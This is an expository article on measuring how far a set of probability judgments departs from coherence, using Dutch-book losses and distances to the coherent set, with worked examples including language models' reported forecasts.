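# Measuring probabilistic incoherence and finding the nearest coherent credences, with application to language models

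## Credences, reported probabilities and what coherence requires

A collection of probability judgments is coherent if at least one probability distribution matches all of them. A person who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of a dry day at 50% is incoherent whatever the weather turns out to be, because the two chances should add up to 100%. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 connected coherence to betting. Someone who bets at incoherent odds will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. Later writers have asked how incoherent a given set of judgments is and which coherent judgments are closest to it.

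Measuring incoherence and finding the nearest coherent credences both have practical uses. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives several examples: a forecaster has to merge conflicting estimates from several experts, a market maker wants to avoid quoting prices that give traders a riskless profit, and a person who learns that their beliefs conflict wants to change them as little as possible. The last example is a language model, whose expressed opinions can shift with small changes in the wording of a question.

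A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for each word or word-fragment that might come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. There are three ways to measure its probability of rain, and they need not agree. One can read the percentage it writes in its answer, look up the probability it assigns to "yes" as the next word when asked whether it will rain, or fit a formula that turns the numbers inside the network into an estimate.

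### Credences and reports

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Most people have a credence close to 1 that they are alive and a lower one that their next talk will go well. A reported probability is the number a person or model gives when asked. People's reports can differ from their credences through rounding, carelessness or dishonesty, but few doubt that some state of confidence lies behind the report. Whether a language model has such a state is in question. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen models about stock returns and tested the answers for coherence. They attribute coherence to the responses, which may not match anything worth calling the model's beliefs. The mathematics applies to any list of numbers attached to propositions, so one can test the reports without settling whether the model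 has beliefs.

### The axioms and the rules that follow from them

Write P(A) for the probability of a proposition A. Andrey Kolmogorov published the standard axioms in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) includes a version for sentences:

1. P(A) is never negative.
2. If A is a logical truth, P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

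The third axiom, additivity, does most of the work. Four familiar rules follow.

- A proposition and its negation sum to 1. "It rains" and "it does not rain" exclude each other, so the probability that one or the other holds is their sum. That one or the other holds is a logical truth, so the sum is 1.
- A proposition is no more probable than anything it entails (monotonicity). Suppose A entails C. Then C is true either along with A or without it, and these two cases exclude each other, so P(C) = P(A) + P(C and not A). The last term cannot be negative.
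- A conjunction is no more probable than either of its parts. "It rains and the train is late" entails "the train is late", so this is monotonicity again.
- The members of a partition sum to 1. A partition is a list of propositions exactly one of which must be true, such as "no goals", "one goal" and "two or more goals". Additivity, applied one member at a time, gives the probability that some member is true, and that is 1.

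Splitting B into the cases where A is true and where A is false gives the rule of total probability, P(B) = P(A and B) + P(not A and B). Splitting by cases also gives P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), because adding P(A) to P(B) counts the overlap twice.

The axioms describe a function that covers every proposition one can build from the original ones with "and", "or" and "not". Nobody has credences in all of those propositions or asks a model about all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a weaker requirement, which goes back to de Finetti. An agent may leave gaps if one could fill them, without changing the existing numbers, to get a function that obeys the axioms. A tester can apply this weaker requirement to an event set, the finite list of propositions whose probabilities the tester collects and compares.

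### Four reports about rain and a train

Suppose someone asks a language model for four probabilities, each in a fresh conversation so that no answer can draw on an earlier one. The model gives 0.6 to "it rains tomorrow" (A), 0.5 to "it does not rain tomorrow", 0.3 to "the train is late" (B) and 0.4 to "it rains tomorrow and the train is late". Each number is plausible on its own, but the first two sum to 1.1 rather than 1, which breaks the rule for negation. The probability of the conjunction, 0.4, is also higher than the 0.3 given to B, which breaks the rule for conjunction.

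One can spot these two faults by eye, but a general test needs the idea of a world, which is one logically possible combination of truth values for everything in the event set. The four propositions have sixteen combinations of true and false, but only four are worlds. Any combination in which it both rains and does not rain, for instance, is impossible. Each column in the table is a world, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

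| Proposition | Rain, train late | Rain, train on time | Dry, train late | Dry, train on time | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| not A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

We write *M* for the grid of 0s and 1s, and *p* for the column of reports. A probability distribution over the worlds is a list *π* of four nonnegative weights that sum to 1. For each proposition, the product *Mπ* gives the total weight of the worlds in which that proposition is true. By additivity, this total is the proposition's probability, so the reports are coherent exactly when *p* = *Mπ* for some distribution *π*.

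No such *π* gives the four reports. The bottom row requires a weight of 0.4 on the world with rain and a late train. The row for B requires that weight and the weight of "dry, train late" to sum to 0.3, so "dry, train late" must get −0.1. The row for A then gives "rain, train on time" a weight of 0.2, and the row for "not A" gives the last world 0.6. These are the only weights that reproduce the reports, and they have one fault for each rule the reports break, since one weight is negative and the weights sum to 1.1. A model with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 would instead report 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, which are coherent.

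### The shape of the coherent set

A list of four reports is a point in four-dimensional space, and so is each column of *M*. *Mπ* is a weighted average of the columns. The coherent set, meaning all the coherent assignments of numbers to the event set, therefore consists of all weighted averages of the worlds. This set is called the convex hull of the worlds. It is a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid without dents or holes, and its corners are the worlds.

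With three propositions one can draw it. Hess and Levine use "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy", which have the same logical structure as A, B and "A and B". The coherent set is a tetrahedron with corners at (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0). Each of its four faces corresponds to one inequality:

- P(A and B) ≥ 0
- P(A and B) ≤ P(A)
- P(A and B) ≤ P(B)
- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ 1

Each inequality means that one particular world has a weight of at least zero. The second, for instance, is about the world where it rains and the train is on time, which has weight P(A) − P(A and B). If "not A" is added to the list, the shape is still a tetrahedron, because a coherent agent's fourth number must be 1 − P(A).

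The fourth inequality is easy to overlook. Reports of 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.4 for "A and B" satisfy the conjunction rule, because the conjunction is less probable than either part. But they imply a probability of 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.1 that it rains or the train is late, so no distribution produces them. The matrix test catches such cases even when a checklist of rules would miss them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that answers that pass the test meet every requirement the probability axioms place on them, so no further coherence test of the same data could fail them. The corners of the polytope are also easy to write down for any event set, whereas a full list of its faces takes more work.

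Whether a model passes a coherence test depends on which events the test includes. If the tester had asked only about A and B, the model's answers of 0.6 and 0.3 would have passed, as would any other pair of numbers between 0 and 1, because neither proposition constrains the other. The incoherence appears only when the tester also asks about the conjunction. Passing a test on a short list of events is therefore weak evidence that the model would pass on a longer list.

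The test also assumes that the numbers come from one agent with one body of information. This may not hold for language models, which can answer in different roles, such as a cautious meteorologist in one conversation and an excitable commuter in the next. Andrews suggests fixing a single role for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should cohere at all. Separate conversations don't raise the same problem if the instructions and background information are the same each time, because a new conversation then gives a forecaster no reason to change its estimate. Andrews and Sarkar asked about one event per session in their main experiment because real questions reach a model that way, from users who share no context.

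### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Coherence is a weak requirement. The axioms fix the probabilities of logical truths and contradictions but otherwise leave the starting probabilities open. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. This forecast is absurd, but it is coherent for any set of events. Geometrically, the forecaster's credences lie at a corner of the polytope, with all the weight on a single world.

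An incoherent forecaster can be more accurate than a coherent one. Suppose that tomorrow it rains and the train is late. Someone who was certain of a dry day and a punctual train reported 0, 1, 0 and 0 for the four propositions, and was as wrong as possible on each. The incoherent model's 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 are closer to the truth on all four. In practice, more coherent models do tend to be more accurate. When Andrews and Sarkar ranked their fifteen models by coherence and by accuracy, the rank correlation was 0.91. That result covers only those models on one kind of question, and the definition of coherence does not guarantee it.

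A forecaster is calibrated when about 70% of the propositions to which they give 70% turn out true, and likewise for every other number they use. Calibration does not imply coherence. Suppose a forecaster gives rain 0.7 every day, and gives "no rain" 0.4 on half the days and 0.2 on the other half. If it rains on 60% of the first group of days and 80% of the second, the propositions given 0.7 come true 70% of the time, those given 0.4 come true 40% of the time, and those given 0.2 come true 20% of the time. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but incoherent every day, because the probabilities of rain and "no rain" sum to 1.1 or 0.9 instead of 1.

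Checking coherence requires only the answers and the logical relations between the questions, without the outcomes needed to check accuracy or calibration. One can therefore check the coherence of forecasts about events ten years away, or of answers to questions that nobody will ever settle.

### Why a yes-or-no verdict is too coarse

Probabilism is the view that credences ought to obey the probability axioms. The standard objection is that nobody can do this. Credences that should sum to 1 would have to do so exactly, so even a sum of 1.001 would be incoherent. Every logical truth, however long, would also need a credence of 1. In matrix terms, a logical truth is a row of 1s, so every distribution over the worlds gives it probability 1. A person who gives 0.9 to a complicated tautology because they have not yet worked through it is therefore incoherent.

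Defenders of probabilism have a reasonable answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains by distinguishing two senses of "ought". Credences ought to be coherent in the sense that they would be if things were ideal. It does not follow that a person who has failed to notice a conflict among their credences ought to remove it right away, and it would be absurd to pursue coherence above everything else. But an ideal that everyone falls short of is of little use for comparing agents unless we can tell how far short each one falls. Defenders therefore need degrees of incoherence, and some reason to think that less of it is better.

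Comparing language models also requires a measure of how incoherent they are. All fifteen models in the study by Andrews and Sarkar were incoherent on average, so classifying them only as coherent or incoherent would not have distinguished them. The study measured incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. This was roughly 0.2 for the most incoherent model and 0.002 for the least, about a hundredfold difference.

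Counting broken rules does not measure how incoherent a model's reports are, because it ignores how far each rule is broken. The model with the rain and train reports breaks two rules, each by 0.1. Another model might give 0.9 to rain, 0.9 to no rain, and 0.3 and 0.2 to the other two questions. It would break only one rule, but by 0.8, and few people would call it the more coherent one.

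## Measuring incoherence by guaranteed betting loss

The further an agent's betting prices are from coherent, the more an opponent can be sure of winning, so the agent's guaranteed loss reflects how far it breaks each rule.

The calculation needs a standard form of bet. De Finetti's bet on a proposition, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, has a stake S and a price qS. The buyer pays qS and collects S if the proposition is true, for a net gain of S − qS. If it is false, the buyer loses qS. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain regards 60 cents as the fair price of a $1 bet on rain, and should be as willing to sell the bet at that price as to buy it. The agent sets the prices, and then an opponent, the bettor, chooses the propositions, the stakes and which side to take.

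The bettor chooses whether to buy or sell, so they can profit from prices that are too low as well as too high. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* discusses someone who gives 0.2 to heads and 0.2 to tails. The bettor buys both $1 bets for a total of 40 cents and collects $1 however the coin lands. Against the model that gave 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, the bettor would instead sell both bets for $1.10 and pay out $1.

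### De Finetti's theorem

According to de Finetti's theorem, a Dutch book exists against a list of prices exactly when the list is incoherent.

If the prices are coherent, some distribution *π* over the worlds reproduces them. When the bettor's profit in each world is weighted by *π*, a bet at 0.6 on a proposition whose worlds have a total weight of 0.6 averages to zero, whichever side the bettor takes. Any collection of such bets also averages to zero, so the profit cannot be positive in every world. The theorem is named after de Finetti, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this half to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955.

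Now suppose the prices are incoherent. The list *p* is then a point outside the coherent set. Since the coherent set is a solid without dents, a flat surface fits between it and the point. Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, builds the proof on this fact, the separating hyperplane theorem. The direction perpendicular to the surface, pointing from *p* towards the coherent set, has one number for each proposition. The bettor uses those numbers as stakes *b*, with a positive number for a bet on the proposition and a negative one for a bet against it. If *v* is the column of 0s and 1s for some world, the bettor's profit in that world is

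Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ).

This is positive for every world because every world lies on the opposite side of the surface from *p*, so the stakes are a Dutch book.

With only "rain" and "no rain", the coherent set is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the agent's prices give the point (0.6, 0.5), just above it. The shortest path back to the segment lowers both prices equally, so the stakes are −1 and −1. The bettor therefore bets equal amounts against each proposition, and the agent loses 10 cents.

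### Why the loss needs a divisor

If the stakes are $1,000 instead of $1, the same agent loses $100 instead of 10 cents, though its opinions are no worse than before. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) points out that the guaranteed loss from a Dutch book can be made as large as one likes unless something limits the stakes. To measure incoherence, we therefore have to divide the loss by some measure of how much betting took place, and different divisors give different measures of incoherence.

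In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane treat each bet as an investment by both parties. Each party puts the most it could lose into escrow until the outcome is known. If the agent buys a $1 bet for 60 cents, the agent deposits 60 cents and the bettor deposits 40 cents. The rate of loss is the guaranteed loss divided by the agent's escrow, and the rate of profit is the same loss divided by the bettor's escrow.

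The bettor's best bets depend on the divisor, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999). Suppose exactly one of three events must happen and the agent's prices for them are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. If the bettor sells the agent a $1 bet on each, the agent pays $1.50 and gets back $1, losing 50 cents. The bettor has deposited 40, 30 and 80 cents, or $1.50 in all, so the rate of profit is 1/3.

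The bettor can do better by ignoring the third event. The agent then pays $1.30 for two bets, of which at most one can win, and loses at least 30 cents. The bettor's escrow falls to 70 cents, so the rate of profit is 3/7, or about 43%. Selling the third bet would bring in another 20 cents but tie up another 80. If the third bet sold for 30 cents, including it would leave the rate of profit unchanged, and at any higher price including it would raise the rate.

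Prices of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 also sum to 1.5, but here the bettor must sell bets on all three events to guarantee a profit. Selling only two brings in $1, all of which the bettor may have to pay out. Selling all three yields a profit of 50 cents on an escrow of $1.50, so the rate of profit is 1/3.

### Neutral measures

The rate of loss can be the same for small and large errors when a single price is incoherent on its own. Suppose an agent gives a contradiction a credence of 0.001 and so pays a tenth of a cent for a $1 bet that cannot win. The agent loses the whole deposit, so the rate of loss is 1, the highest possible. It would also be 1 if the agent had paid 50 cents. At a price of zero there is no loss, so the measure jumps from its lowest value to its highest as soon as the price rises above zero.

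Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, avoid the jump by using the stake as the escrow. This is neutral between the two parties, since the stake in an ordinary bet is the total they deposit. The loss on the contradiction is then 0.001 in one case and 0.5 in the other. They propose this measure for uncertainty about logic and mathematics, such as the value of the sixth decimal digit of π.

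With several bets, one also needs a rule for combining their escrows into a total. Seidenfeld and colleagues require that the total not depend on the order of the bets, double when every escrow doubles, never fall when a single escrow rises, stay the same when a bet with no escrow is added, and not exceed the sum of the escrows. Every permitted total therefore lies between the largest escrow and the sum. It cannot be less than the largest escrow because shrinking all the others to zero would not raise the total.

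With stakes as escrows, the two extremes give the measures that matter most here. The neutral/sum loss is the largest guaranteed loss when the stakes total at most 1, and the neutral/max loss is the largest guaranteed loss when each stake is at most 1. Capping the total or largest stake has the same effect as dividing the loss by it, because the loss grows in proportion to the stakes.

The table gives all four measures for the three-event prices.

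| Measure | Prices 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 | Prices 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of loss | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Rate of profit | 3/7 | 1/3 |
| Neutral/sum loss | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Neutral/max loss | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Only the rate of profit differs between the two agents, because bets on expensive events require little money from the bettor. That has little to do with how badly the agent's opinions fit together, so the neutral measures seem better for comparing agents.

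### The rain and train reports

Finding the neutral/sum loss is a linear program, meaning a problem in which one maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Write *M*ᵢⱼ for the entry for proposition i and world j in the earlier grid *M*. Andrews states the problem in a form equivalent to this one:

- choose stakes *b*ᵢ and a number *t* so as to make *t* as large as possible
- subject to Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ≥ *t* for every world j
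- and Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

The left side of the second line is the bettor's profit in world j, so *t* is a profit the bettor makes in every world. Writing each stake as the difference of two nonnegative numbers, one for betting on the proposition and one for betting against it, removes the absolute values. For the neutral/max loss, the last line becomes |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1 for each proposition. Standard software solves either problem quickly unless the list of worlds is very long.

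In the rain and train reports, the prices of A ("it rains"), "not A" and "A and B" are too high relative to the rest, so the bettor bets against them. The price of B ("the train is late") is too low, so the bettor bets on it. The table shows the bettor's profit in each world when every stake is $1.

| Bettor's position | Rain, train late | Rain, train on time | Dry, train late | Dry, train on time |
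|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against A at 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Against not A at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| On B at 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Against "A and B" at 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The bettor makes at least 20 cents in every world, and the neutral/max loss is 0.2. The bettor gains 10 cents from the bets against A and "not A", which exploit the fault in negation, and at least 10 cents from the other two bets, which exploit the fault in conjunction.

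The four stakes sum to $4, so the neutral/sum loss is 0.2/4 = 0.05 per dollar staked. The bettor could get the same rate with just two bets totaling $1, which guarantee 5 cents. They could stake 50 cents against A and 50 cents against "not A", or 50 cents on B and 50 cents against "A and B".

Weights of 0.35, 0.2, 0 and 0.45 on the four worlds, in the order of the table, show that no other bets do better. The four propositions then have probabilities of 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.35, each 0.05 away from the agent's price, so a $1 bet on or against any of them earns the bettor at most 5 cents on average. A guaranteed profit cannot exceed the average profit, so the bettor cannot guarantee more than 5 cents per dollar staked. For the neutral/max loss, weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0.4 show that the limit is 20 cents. With these weights, bets on or against A and B average zero profit, and bets on or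 against the other two propositions average at most 10 cents each.

Nau shows that searching for a distribution that fits the prices and searching for a sure-win bet are dual linear programs. The same duality makes each neutral loss equal a distance between the agent's prices and the coherent set.

### The swamping objection

The philosopher Julia Staffel objects to the neutral/sum loss because only the agent's worst Dutch book affects it, so smaller faults elsewhere don't add to the total.

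Suppose an agent gives 0.6 to a proposition p, 0.5 to not-p and 0.9 to a tautology. A bettor who sells the agent $1 bets on both p and not-p earns 10 cents on total stakes of $2, a rate of 0.05. Buying a $1 bet on the tautology from the agent for 90 cents also earns 10 cents, but on a stake of $1, a rate of 0.1. Making all three bets earns 20 cents on stakes of $3, a rate of about 0.067. The bettor gets the highest rate by betting only on the tautology, so the neutral/sum loss is 0.1. It would still be 0.1 if the agent's credences in p and not-p were coherent.

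If one book earns *a* on stakes of *b* and another earns *c* on stakes of *d*, together they earn a combined rate of (*a* + *c*)/(*b* + *d*), which lies between *a*/*b* and *c*/*d*. Adding a second, separate book can therefore never raise the rate above the better of the two individual rates. So an agent with two equally bad faults in unrelated areas gets the same score as an agent with only one of them, although most people would call the agent with two faults more incoherent.

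Swamping can even reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose the agent in Staffel's example raises its credence in not-p from 0.5 to 0.58 and in the tautology from 0.9 to 0.91. The error in p and not-p grows from 0.1 to 0.18, while the error in the tautology shrinks by only 0.01. Each book now guarantees a loss of 0.09 per dollar staked, so the neutral/sum loss falls from 0.1 to 0.09, and the agent counts as less incoherent than before. The neutral/max loss adds the two errors and rises from 0.2 to 0.27, which seems more sensible.

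The rain and train reports have the same problem. Suppose the model lowers its probability of a dry day from 0.5 to 0.4, so that the probabilities of rain and no rain sum to 1. It still gives "A and B" a higher probability than B, and the bettor can still earn 5 cents per dollar from that. The neutral/sum loss stays at 0.05, although the model has repaired one of its two faults. The neutral/max loss falls by half, from 0.2 to 0.1. If the model then lowers "A and B" to 0.3 as well, both losses fall to zero. The neutral/sum loss falls only at the second repair, whichever fault the model repairs first.

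This is a serious defect in a measure meant to guide improvement, because someone who cannot become fully coherent needs to know whether a partial repair is worth making, and neutral/sum often doesn't show this. De Bona and Staffel, citing Staffel's earlier work, therefore cap the stake of each bet at 1, which gives the neutral/max loss.

### What can be said for neutral/sum

The neutral/max loss depends heavily on the number of questions. Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain on one day. Its neutral/max loss is 0.1. If the model makes the same error for each of a hundred days, the loss is 10, even though the model handles negation no worse than before. The neutral/sum loss, which Andrews and Sarkar used, is 0.05 in both cases.

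Neutral/sum is also easy to interpret when the errors are small. Seidenfeld and colleagues ask whether rounding a coherent distribution to ten decimal places is as bad as rounding it to two, since both can make the prices incoherent. Rounding to two places moves each price by at most 0.005, so by the averaging argument above, the neutral/sum loss is at most 0.005, however many prices there are. For ten places, the limit is a hundred million times smaller. The neutral/max loss has no such fixed limit, because small rounding errors can add up over a long list of prices.

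One compromise is to divide the neutral/max loss by the number of propositions. This gives 0.05 for the four original rain and train reports, and 0.025 after the model repairs one fault. But a tester could lower this average by adding questions with no logical connection to the others. Adding 96 such questions would reduce the original reports' score from 0.05 to 0.002 without changing the neutral/sum loss.

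Longer tests can still raise the neutral/sum score. Adding questions gives the bettor more options and removes none, so the loss can rise but never fall. If a model's errors vary randomly from day to day, asking about more days makes a very large error more likely, and that error alone determines the score. Neutral/max is the better measure of total incoherence when models face the same questions. Neutral/sum is more useful when the tests differ in length and the errors are similar in size, or when the aim is to measure the worst fault.

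### If nobody is betting

Most people with incoherent credences never meet a bettor who exploits them, and nobody has to bet with a language model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons to doubt that the threat of losing money could make incoherence irrational. An agent can refuse to bet, or may have no reason to expect a clever opponent. If an opponent took the other side of every bet in a Dutch book, the agent would even be guaranteed a profit. The philosopher Alan Hájek turned this last point into a "Czech Book" argument that one ought to be incoherent, and also showed how to block it. If agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones, coherent agents will also take a guaranteed profit, so incoherence has no advantage.

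A better reply is that the loss shows an inconsistency in how the agent values things, whether or not anyone trades. Ramsey and de Finetti both thought of incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, describes what consistency requires when valuing contracts, including that a contract paying a pound of gold no matter what is worth a pound of gold. Similarly, someone who owns a $1 bet on rain and a $1 bet on no rain is certain to receive $1. At the model's prices, this dollar is worth $1.10 when described as two bets and $1 when described as a dollar.

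This reply assumes that two bets together are worth the sum of their separate prices. A critic may object that this comes close to assuming additivity, the axiom that Dutch books were supposed to justify. This is a serious objection to using Dutch books to prove that credences ought to be coherent, but it matters much less when betting loss is used as a measure, because people who use the measure have already accepted the axioms and want to know how far an agent departs from them.

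Incoherence can also do harm when no bets are involved. Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss statisticians who always choose the test with a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis. With imprecise data, the best such test has an 81.4% chance of missing a real effect, and the statistician prefers it to a test with error chances of 7% and 76.6%. With more precise data, the statistician prefers a test with error chances of 5% and 8.8% to one with 3% and 13.1%. If a coin toss decides which kind of data arrives, the two preferred tests have average error chances of 5% and 45.1%, while the other two average 5% and 44.9%. The convention therefore makes the statistician miss slightly more real effects without rejecting fewer true hypotheses.

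## Measuring incoherence by distance from the coherent set

One can also measure incoherence without bets, as the shortest distance from an agent's reported credences to the set of coherent credences. This distance meets Hess and Levine's basic requirement for any measure of incoherence, because it is never negative and is zero exactly when the credences are coherent.

Many kinds of distance meet that requirement. Write *p*ᵢ for the report on proposition i, *q*ᵢ for the probability that some coherent assignment gives it, and call *q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ the gap. Three common distances combine the gaps in different ways:

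- The sum distance is Σᵢ |*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|.
- The Euclidean distance is the square root of Σᵢ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)².
- The largest-gap distance is the biggest single |*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|.

In each case, the agent's incoherence is the smallest value that any coherent *q* can achieve.

### The rain and train reports under each distance

The reports for A ("it rains") and "not A" sum to 1.1, so they must move by at least 0.1 in total. The report for "A and B" is 0.1 higher than the report for B ("the train is late"), so those two must also move by at least 0.1 in total. The sum distance is therefore at least 0.2, and several coherent assignments achieve this minimum.

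Splitting each pair's correction equally between its two reports minimises the Euclidean distance, because one large move adds more to the sum of squares than two moves of half the size. Every report then moves by 0.05, and the distance is √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.1. The equal split also minimises the largest gap, which is 0.05.

| Proposition | Report | Nearest by Euclidean and largest-gap distance | Nearest by sum distance | Equally near by sum distance |
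|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| not A | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The sum distance does not depend on how the correction is divided within each pair, so there are often many nearest coherent assignments. The Euclidean distance always gives exactly one, because the coherent set is convex.

The largest-gap distance can also leave several coherent assignments tied for nearest, including some that change probabilities that were never in conflict. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2026), in *An Approach to Inconsistency-Tolerant Reasoning About Probability Based on Łukasiewicz Logic*, discuss a database that gives one proposition probabilities of both 0.3 and 0.4, and gives an unrelated proposition 0.6. Changing both conflicting numbers to 0.35 produces a largest gap of 0.05. The unrelated number can then move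 anywhere between 0.55 and 0.65 without increasing the largest gap, though there was no reason to change it. They propose repairing the worst conflict first, then the next worst, and leaving alone any probability that isn't in conflict.

### Why betting loss is a distance

For these reports, the sum distance equals the neutral/max loss (both are 0.2), and the largest-gap distance equals the neutral/sum loss (both are 0.05). De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, proved that these equalities always hold. As De Bona and Staffel state the first equality, the most an agent can be sure to lose when no stake exceeds 1 is the smallest sum distance from its credences to coherent ones.

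A limit on the sum of the stakes goes with the largest gap, and a limit on the largest stake goes with the sum of the gaps. The reason for this seemingly crossed pairing is in the proof. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short version for neutral/sum, and Andrews and Sarkar use essentially the same argument. With a change in the last step, the argument covers both losses.

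1. Fix the bettor's stakes *b*. The guaranteed profit is the smallest value of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) over all the worlds *v*.
2. Replace the worlds by coherent assignments. Every coherent *q* is a weighted average of worlds, so Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) is a weighted average of the profits in those worlds and cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Each world is itself a coherent assignment, so the minimum over all coherent *q* equals the minimum over the worlds.
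3. Let the bettor choose the best stakes within the limit. The guaranteed loss is then max over *b* of [min over *q* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)].
4. Swap the order, to get min over *q* of [max over *b* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)].
5. Work out the inner maximum. With *q* fixed, the bettor knows every gap. If the stakes may total at most 1, the bettor does best to put the whole dollar on the proposition with the largest gap, since spreading it over several propositions would earn only an average of their gaps. If each stake may be as large as 1, the bettor does best to stake a dollar on every proposition and earns the sum of the gaps. Minimising over *q* gives the largest-gap distance in one case and the sum distance in the other.

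Only step 4 needs a theorem. The sum can be treated as the payoff of a game in which a bettor chooses *b* to make it large and an opponent chooses *q* to make it small. The bettor moves first in step 3 and second in step 4. Moving second can never hurt the bettor, so the swap cannot lower the result. By the minimax theorem, the swap cannot raise the result either if each player chooses from a closed, bounded, convex set (one that contains the line segment between any two of its points) and the payoff is linear in each player's choice, up to a constant, when the other's choice is fixed. The permitted stakes, the coherent set and the payoff meet these conditions.

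The earlier three-event prices of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 give another check. Lowering each by 1/6 makes them coherent. The largest gap is 1/6, which equals the neutral/sum loss found earlier, and the gaps sum to 1/2, which equals the neutral/max loss.

If the squares of the stakes can sum to at most 1, the bettor in step 5 does best to make each stake proportional to its gap, and the guaranteed loss then equals the Euclidean distance. For the rain and train reports, the four stakes are 50 cents each and the guaranteed loss is 10 cents, half the 20 cents guaranteed by four $1 stakes.

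### The best bets point towards the nearest coherent assignment

Moving the rain and train reports to the nearest coherent assignment by Euclidean distance changes them by −0.05, −0.05, +0.05 and −0.05. The bettor's stakes in the 20-cent Dutch book were −1, −1, +1 and −1. The bettor therefore bets against each proposition whose price has to fall and on the one whose price has to rise.

This holds in general. Under neutral/max, if a nearest assignment changes a proposition's price, the best Dutch book places a full stake on that proposition in the direction of the change. Under neutral/sum, the best book places stakes only on propositions with the largest gap. With the Euclidean limit, the vector of stakes points along the shortest line from the reports to the coherent set, which is the perpendicular direction from the proof of de Finetti's theorem.

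An example from Andrews and Sarkar has the same pattern. They measured a stock's daily return in units of its recent standard deviation. A language model gave probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities sum to only 0.7833. A bettor who stakes a third of a dollar on each narrow range and a third against the wide one is sure to make about 1.1 cents. The matching repair raises the probability of each narrow range by about 0.011 and lowers that of the wide range by the same amount.

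The duality also explains why the coherent weights used earlier showed that no other bets did better. No Dutch book within the limit on stakes can guarantee a profit greater than the distance from the reports to any coherent assignment. The profit from any such Dutch book is therefore also a lower limit on the distance.

De Bona and Staffel describe how an agent can use the nearest coherent assignments to form an opinion about a new proposition without repairing any existing credences. Adding a credence can never reduce the distance, but it leaves the sum distance unchanged if the new credence fits some nearest coherent assignment. For the rain and train reports, every assignment nearest by sum distance gives B and "A and B" the same probability, so it gives "it is dry and the train is late" a probability of 0. Adding a report of 0 for that proposition keeps the sum distance at 0.2, while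 adding 0.1 raises it to 0.3.

The example also shows a weakness in this advice, which is that a new opinion can be bad even if it adds no incoherence. The model would become certain that no train is late on a dry day only because it had assigned too high a probability to a conjunction.

### Inconsistent knowledge bases

Computer scientists came to distance measures while working on conflicts in probabilistic knowledge bases. These are lists of probability statements, collected from specialists or data, that an expert system may rely on, and statements from different sources often conflict. Thimm (2012), in *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, finds the smallest total amount by which the stated probabilities must move, up or down, to make the list consistent. For ordinary probabilities, this is the sum distance.

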